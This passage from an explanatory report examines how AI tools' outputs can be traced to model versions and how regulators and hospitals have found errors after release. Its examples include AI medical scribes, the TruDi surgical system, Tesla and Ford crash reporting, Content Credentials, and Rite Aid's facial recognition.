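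The rule probably never covered most scribes. It applied to technology that supports decisions by producing a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis", according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A scribe that suggests a diagnosis might fit that definition, but one that only writes up the conversation probably would not. The requirements also applied to certified record software but not to similar tools from other technology companies, which the record vendors considered unfair.

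ONC had other reasons for the change. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2025), it stated that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or modified any of the information. It had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose better sepsis tools and save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it found no sign of those benefits. Vendors had also reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the descriptions.

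This evidence is weak. The requirement had applied for less than a year, and hospitals have little reason to publish records of who opened a description. The claim about clinicians came from the vendors' trade group, the EHR Association, which had to deal with the cost of compliance. The group said in a statement on the final rule that it was pleased ONC had adopted several of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026). Still, ONC is right that nobody had shown that the descriptions improved care.

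The opponents' best argument is that the descriptions were mainly for hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, not doctors at the bedside. These teams could use a description before buying a tool and later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's performance. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some named these teams as the real audience. The California Department of Justice (2026) also urged the government to reconsider, calling the removal a step backwards for accountability.

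The descriptions would have been only a first step toward tracing a record to a model. A hospital could learn from a revision date that a sepsis tool had changed in March, but it would still need its own record of which version produced each alert.

### Public registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. In Britain, departments fill in a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, where they describe what a tool does, who supplies it and how staff use its output. The form has a field for the model's version. In February 2024, the government announced that every department would have to use the form.

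The register has been far from complete. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records on it in January 2025. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 37 percent of the 87 government bodies that replied had already deployed AI, often for more than one purpose. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because the standard covers only tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Software that writes up an official's meeting might not be covered. A missing entry, like a missing hiring notice in New York, could therefore mean either that no entry was required or that a required one wasn't published.

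A register can still help a lawyer or journalist who would not otherwise know what to ask for. But an entry describes a tool in general, so it can't show which version produced a particular letter or decision.

### Content Credentials for pictures

Content Credentials link a record to a particular output by putting the record in the file itself. A group of companies that includes Adobe and Microsoft developed the standard. When someone takes a photo with a camera that supports the standard, the camera calculates a hash of the picture and stores the hash with details such as the device and the time. It then signs this information with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and check that the picture still has the same hash.

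If the owner edits the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new entry listing the edits, links it to the earlier one and signs the result. An insurer could then see that a photo of a damaged car came from a certain phone and that the owner later used an AI tool to remove an object. If someone changes the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard but leaves the old record in place, the hash no longer matches the picture.

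Google's Pixel 10 phones add Content Credentials to every photo from the built-in camera app. Samsung's Galaxy S25 labels only pictures that the owner has edited with its generative AI tools. The Pixel's label for ordinary photos, "computational capture", covers many kinds of processing, so a reader can tell that software combined or processed the image but not which model drew a particular detail.

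A valid signature also doesn't prove that a picture is true. Someone could photograph a fake image on a screen, as the Reddit user photographed a blurred moon, and get a correctly signed photo. In 2025, a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for the feature.

More often, the record disappears because many websites and messaging apps compress pictures on upload and discard the hidden information. The Washington Post tested this in October 2025 by uploading an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people would miss it. The test used one video, and platforms may have improved since, but it shows that a label attached to a file can be gone by the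 time someone views it.

A missing label doesn't show whether a picture was altered. The picture may come from an older phone or a program that doesn't support the standard. A website may have removed the label, or someone may have taken a screenshot. Anyone who wants to hide an edit can also easily delete the label. If nearly every camera added labels and nearly every website kept them, a missing one might become a reason to ask for the original file.

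### Why vendors keep versions secret

Some vendors have ordinary commercial reasons not to disclose which model they use. If a scribe company named its model, customers might realize they could buy access to it directly, and competitors could copy the company's setup. The company may also have spent months refining its instructions to the model. The AI Act partly accommodates this concern by letting suppliers protect trade secrets when they document their models.

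Security is another reason not to disclose which model a product contains, because an attacker who knows can look up the model's known weaknesses. The G7 guidance is based on the opposite concern, that buyers can't protect themselves against a weakness if they don't know they have the model. Both concerns are valid, which is a good argument for giving customers the list of models without publishing it.

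Vendors may also worry about legal claims. If a hospital could find all 300 notes with the wrong drug, so could the patients' lawyers. This worry explains the secrecy but hardly justifies it, because the same search would let doctors correct the notes before a patient took the wrong medicine.

A vendor could make its notes traceable without revealing most of its secrets. It could label each note with a code, such as "K47", that meant nothing to anyone else. It would have to change the code whenever it changed a model, a setting or an instruction, even if it considered the update trivial. If the version labelled K47 turned out to be faulty, the vendor could tell its customers, and each hospital could find its own affected notes within minutes.

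Hospitals could demand such a code when they buy a scribe. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the information that the American rule required into their contracts, and to ask for it again with every model update. Elsayed recommends contracts that also let the clinic audit the vendor and set out what happens after an incident. A large hospital network could probably insist on these terms, but a family doctor with a monthly subscription would have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

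## Which monitoring schemes have found errors after release?

*Monitoring* is the systematic search for errors after a product is in use. A US order that requires carmakers to report crashes involving driver-assistance software has the best record of the schemes with published results. It helped prompt two investigations that each cover more than two million cars, and Tesla began work on a fix the day after it reported a fatal crash. Clinicians' comments have revealed many kinds of error in AI scribes, but only a small minority of users comment. Reports of injuries from medical devices can give reason to suspect a model, but they rarely show whether it was at fault.

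### What clinicians reported about an AI scribe

Hospitals can collect comments from users cheaply. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied what physicians at a large US hospital system wrote about the scribe Abridge. The data covered 50,123 outpatient visits between June 2024 and early October 2025. The physicians had chosen to use the scribe and could type comments in the app about any note.

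They commented on 467 notes, fewer than one in a hundred. The researchers used software to group similar comments and set aside 77 that were unrelated to safety, such as one-word praise. Of the remaining 390 comments, 72 (18.5 percent) concerned medication, such as misspelled drug names, wrong doses, or vague instructions for a patient who was tapering off a drug. Another 15.1 percent were about discussions missing from the notes, including those about the risks and benefits of surgery. A further 9.5 percent were about the scribe attributing a statement to the wrong person, confusing who was in the room, or recording a wrong past diagnosis.

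The label "safety-related" is too broad for the 390 comments, because about a quarter concerned wording or formatting. Excluding those leaves about 295, or one for every 170 visits.

The comments can't be used to calculate an error rate, because 415 of the 470 physicians never commented and one wrote 151 comments, almost a third of the total. A group of comments about sleep medicine seems to come largely from one specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

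In the University of California, Davis trial, physicians reported problems in about a third of the drafts they rated. If the same share of these 50,123 drafts had problems, nearly 17,000 would have been faulty, and the comments would have covered fewer than 3 percent of them. The products may have differed in quality, but such a large gap suggests that most physicians who noticed an error corrected it without commenting. Dai and colleagues also warn that drafts without comments may still have problems.

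Comments also leave out every error that nobody noticed. In Biro's experiment, most of the doctors missed each error, so they would have had nothing to report. These omissions distort the apparent mix of errors as well as the total. Suppose a scribe misspells 100 drug names and omits 100 allergies. If doctors notice 60 of the misspellings and 20 of the missing allergies, and report a tenth of what they notice, the developer receives six comments about spelling and two about allergies. It might then work on spelling first.

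The researchers also analyzed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other scribes. Some described incorrect vaccination records and invented examination findings. Others thought their scribe prevented mistakes because they no longer had to type while listening. The survey is useful for learning what kinds of error to look for, but not for estimating how common they are.

Physicians could comment as soon as a note appeared, but the researchers analyzed the comments together afterwards. They do not report whether the vendor fixed anything. Some comments praised the scribe for including the final "s" in "restless legs syndrome", which is a small hint that it did, since a doctor would hardly mention the "s" unless it had been missing before. Dai and colleagues hope to build a system that detects safety problems in comments as they arrive, which would save time but still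 depend on doctors noticing the errors.

### Injury reports and the TruDi system

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, collects reports of injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A network of more than 300 clinical facilities sends further reports through a secure online system, according to an April newsletter from the FDA (2026).

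A report identifies the device, but it doesn't have to mention an AI model inside it. A surgeon who doesn't know that an update added a model has no reason to mention one. The FDA publishes a list of devices with AI, but it compiled the list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and warns that the list is incomplete.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared the list with reports filed between 2021 and October 2025. At least 1,401 reports concerned a listed device, but only about 115 (8 percent) mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest could be about anything from a broken cable to a model fault that nobody recognized.

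The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head during sinus operations. It had been on sale for about three years when its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. By then the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Over roughly the next four years, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and injuries, about nine times as many per year. According to the reports, at least ten people were hurt, mostly after the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued.

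The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that AI caused the injuries. The reports don't include the number of operations, so part of the increase could come from wider use. Several reports can describe the same incident. It is unclear which part of the system failed. Acclarent said the AI identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated the shortest valid path between two points. Most of the reported injuries involved the position of the instruments, which a fault in the older tracking technology could also explain.

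Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports only show that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused the injuries. The company is right that the reports don't prove a causal link, but its reply doesn't establish that the model worked correctly. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and Reuters could not check the supporting documents because a court order keeps them confidential.

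There were at least 16 reports that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to the way the data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each. Medtronic may well be right, but nobody can check its account from the public reports.

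Recalls are better evidence that somebody acted on a problem. Reuters reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 devices with AI to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43 percent came less than a year after authorization, about twice the rate for all devices authorized under similar rules. Some of the 182 recalls may not involve a faulty model, because a device that contains AI can also be recalled for its battery or packaging.

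The FDA may also find it harder to investigate such reports. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 people in its main unit for assessing medical AI left in early 2025 after the government began cutting staff. A government spokesperson said the agency was applying the same rigorous standards as before and still recruiting experts.

Errors by AI scribes may never enter this system. Dai and colleagues note that it is unclear whether US rules treat scribes as medical devices.

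### Crash reports that carmakers must file

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, has required carmakers to report serious crashes involving systems that control both steering and speed while the driver watches the road. These systems include Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and Ford's BlueCruise. Carmakers must report the crashes even if nobody suspects the software. Drivers know when they have switched such a system on, but a police officer or the family of someone in another car may not know it was in use.

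NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a carmaker to report a crash if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The carmaker must report even if it believes the software worked perfectly.

The older reporting rules were much less useful for finding faults in driver assistance systems. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the reports did not identify which cars had them, and carmakers had to report a death only if someone was already alleging a defect.

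The 30-second window also matters because a driver may take control just before a crash. A letter from Senator Markey's office criticizes Tesla for using a five-second window in its own safety statistics. If a driver took control eight seconds before hitting another car, the crash could appear in the government's data but not in Tesla's count.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after Tesla reported four crashes in which FSD was in use and visibility was poor. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. FSD relies on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can impair. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes reviewed did not recognize that its view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the collision. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million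 cars.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. The timing suggests that the duty to report prompted the update, although the same internal review could have led to both the report and the update. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed it, or in which cars.

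NHTSA was still asking Tesla for evidence in its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The drivers knew they were using driver assistance, but the agency wrote that they may not have known that conditions had impaired the system's ability to detect the road.

The order also contributed to a second investigation, as did complaints from owners and news stories. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million Teslas and concerns alleged violations such as driving through red lights.

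### Why Tesla reported 70 times as many crashes as Ford

Carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford reported 35. These figures come from *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents.

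Tesla learned of 83 percent of the incidents it reported from data its cars sent to the company. Ford's cars also send data, but the data doesn't show whether an airbag has gone off. In February and March 2024, Ford cars with BlueCruise switched on hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Ford learned of the first crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum, and of the second about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

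Comparing the totals would therefore unfairly favor Ford. The carmaker that monitors its cars most closely looks the most dangerous, which gives the others little reason to improve their monitoring. NHTSA also does not collect the number of cars on the road or the distance they travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. In 2025 the agency was planning a permanent rule that would require both figures, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

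The data recorded by the cars was also incomplete. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module failed to record the crash. In Philadelphia, it recorded only the last two seconds before impact. Without Ford's help, the NTSB and the police could not have found out whether BlueCruise was on. Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations.

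In letters sent in April, the NTSB (2026) recommended that new cars with these systems record whether the system was on and notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, from the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, argues that a carmaker's duty to report begins only when it receives notice of a crash, so a company can avoid reporting by not collecting crash information. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes, which would remove the incentive not to collect it.

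Even Tesla's data has gaps. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists reports that Tesla may have submitted late, many of them several months or more after the crash. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Separately, NHTSA found that Tesla may have missed some of the crashes in poor visibility because of how it stored and labeled its data.

Carmakers can ask NHTSA to keep three details from the public: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the description of the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the latest deaths in records redacted this way. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update. Similarly, a hospital usually can't trace a medical note to the version of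 the AI scribe that wrote it.

NHTSA estimates that all this reporting takes companies 19,208 hours a year in total, roughly the work of nine full-time employees. That seems a modest amount of work for information about software that controls millions of cars.

### Why British rules may not cover AI scribes

England has no similar duty for AI scribes. NHS England keeps a register of suppliers, who certify for themselves that they meet its standards. The register can save a hospital some work when it chooses a product, but a supplier can honestly certify a scribe and later introduce an error with an update. Nobody seems to have published an error found through the register.

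Stanciuc writes that the health service in England uses twenty-seven scribes, with no England-wide oversight. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates medical devices in Britain, has not classified scribes as devices. Under guidance it published in August 2026, software that only transcribes speech is not a medical device, but software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment may well be.

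Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the British regulator. The vendor of an AI scribe that does not count as a device has no such duty, even when the scribe records the wrong drug. Stanciuc points out that vendors therefore have an incentive to describe their products as passive transcribers.

The boundary makes some sense, because software that suggests a treatment can directly influence a doctor's decision. But doctors also base decisions on the notes. If a scribe puts the wrong drug in a letter, the next doctor may prescribe it, even if the software wasn't designed to give advice. A narrower rule could require scribe vendors to report serious errors without requiring full device approval.

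### Rite Aid's undisclosed facial recognition

Regulators can also investigate a company under general consumer law. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 without telling customers. The software compared shoppers' faces with pictures of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing, and alerted staff when it found a match.

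Many of the matches were wrong. According to the FTC's complaint, employees followed customers around stores, searched them or accused them in front of their families, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid allegedly did not test the software's accuracy before using it or track wrong matches afterwards. It had also discouraged employees from telling customers about the software, so a wrongly accused customer would probably have blamed the employee rather than a model.

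Rite Aid agreed to a settlement that banned it from using facial recognition for security for five years and made it delete the pictures and any models it had built from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to test the system's accuracy before launch and regularly afterwards, including whether accuracy varied by characteristics such as race and sex. It would have to put up notices in stores, tell people when it added them to the database or acted against them because of a match, and answer complaints in writing. It would have to stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

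These conditions are stronger than a disclosure rule alone, because they combine notices with tests and let people challenge a particular match. But they came more than three years after Rite Aid, by its own account, had stopped using the technology. The company disputed the allegations, which it said concerned a pilot program in a limited number of stores. It closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban had ended, so nobody will find out how well the testing rules would have worked.

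### What the productive schemes share

The Tesla investigations depended on a duty to report, data from the car, and a regulator that could demand more. If any of these had been missing, NHTSA might have learned very little. Ford had the same duty as Tesla but much less useful crash data. Physicians who use scribes have the information but no duty to share it, and most of them never commented.

An outsider's legal powers matter most when the evidence is embarrassing. The documents Tesla gave NHTSA included one titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla would be unlikely to have published it voluntarily. Access to the province's test results likewise allowed the auditor in Ontario to show that approved scribes had made errors.

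Crash reporting also has the advantage that people can recognize a crash without knowing anything about the car's software, whereas a wrong drug in a medical note may go unnoticed for years. A duty to report known errors would therefore help less with AI scribes than with cars, unless somebody also looked for unreported errors.

A hospital could check for errors by an AI scribe by regularly comparing randomly chosen notes with their recordings. Suppose an update causes the scribe to record the wrong drug in one note out of 200. If reviewers recognize the error whenever they see it, a sample of 600 notes has about a 95 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). At ten minutes a note, the review would take 100 hours, which a large hospital could manage a few times a year. The hospital would have to keep the audio only until the reviewers had finished, and it would not have to rely on someone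 noticing an error by chance, which is how Kriesel found the one in the Xerox scanners.
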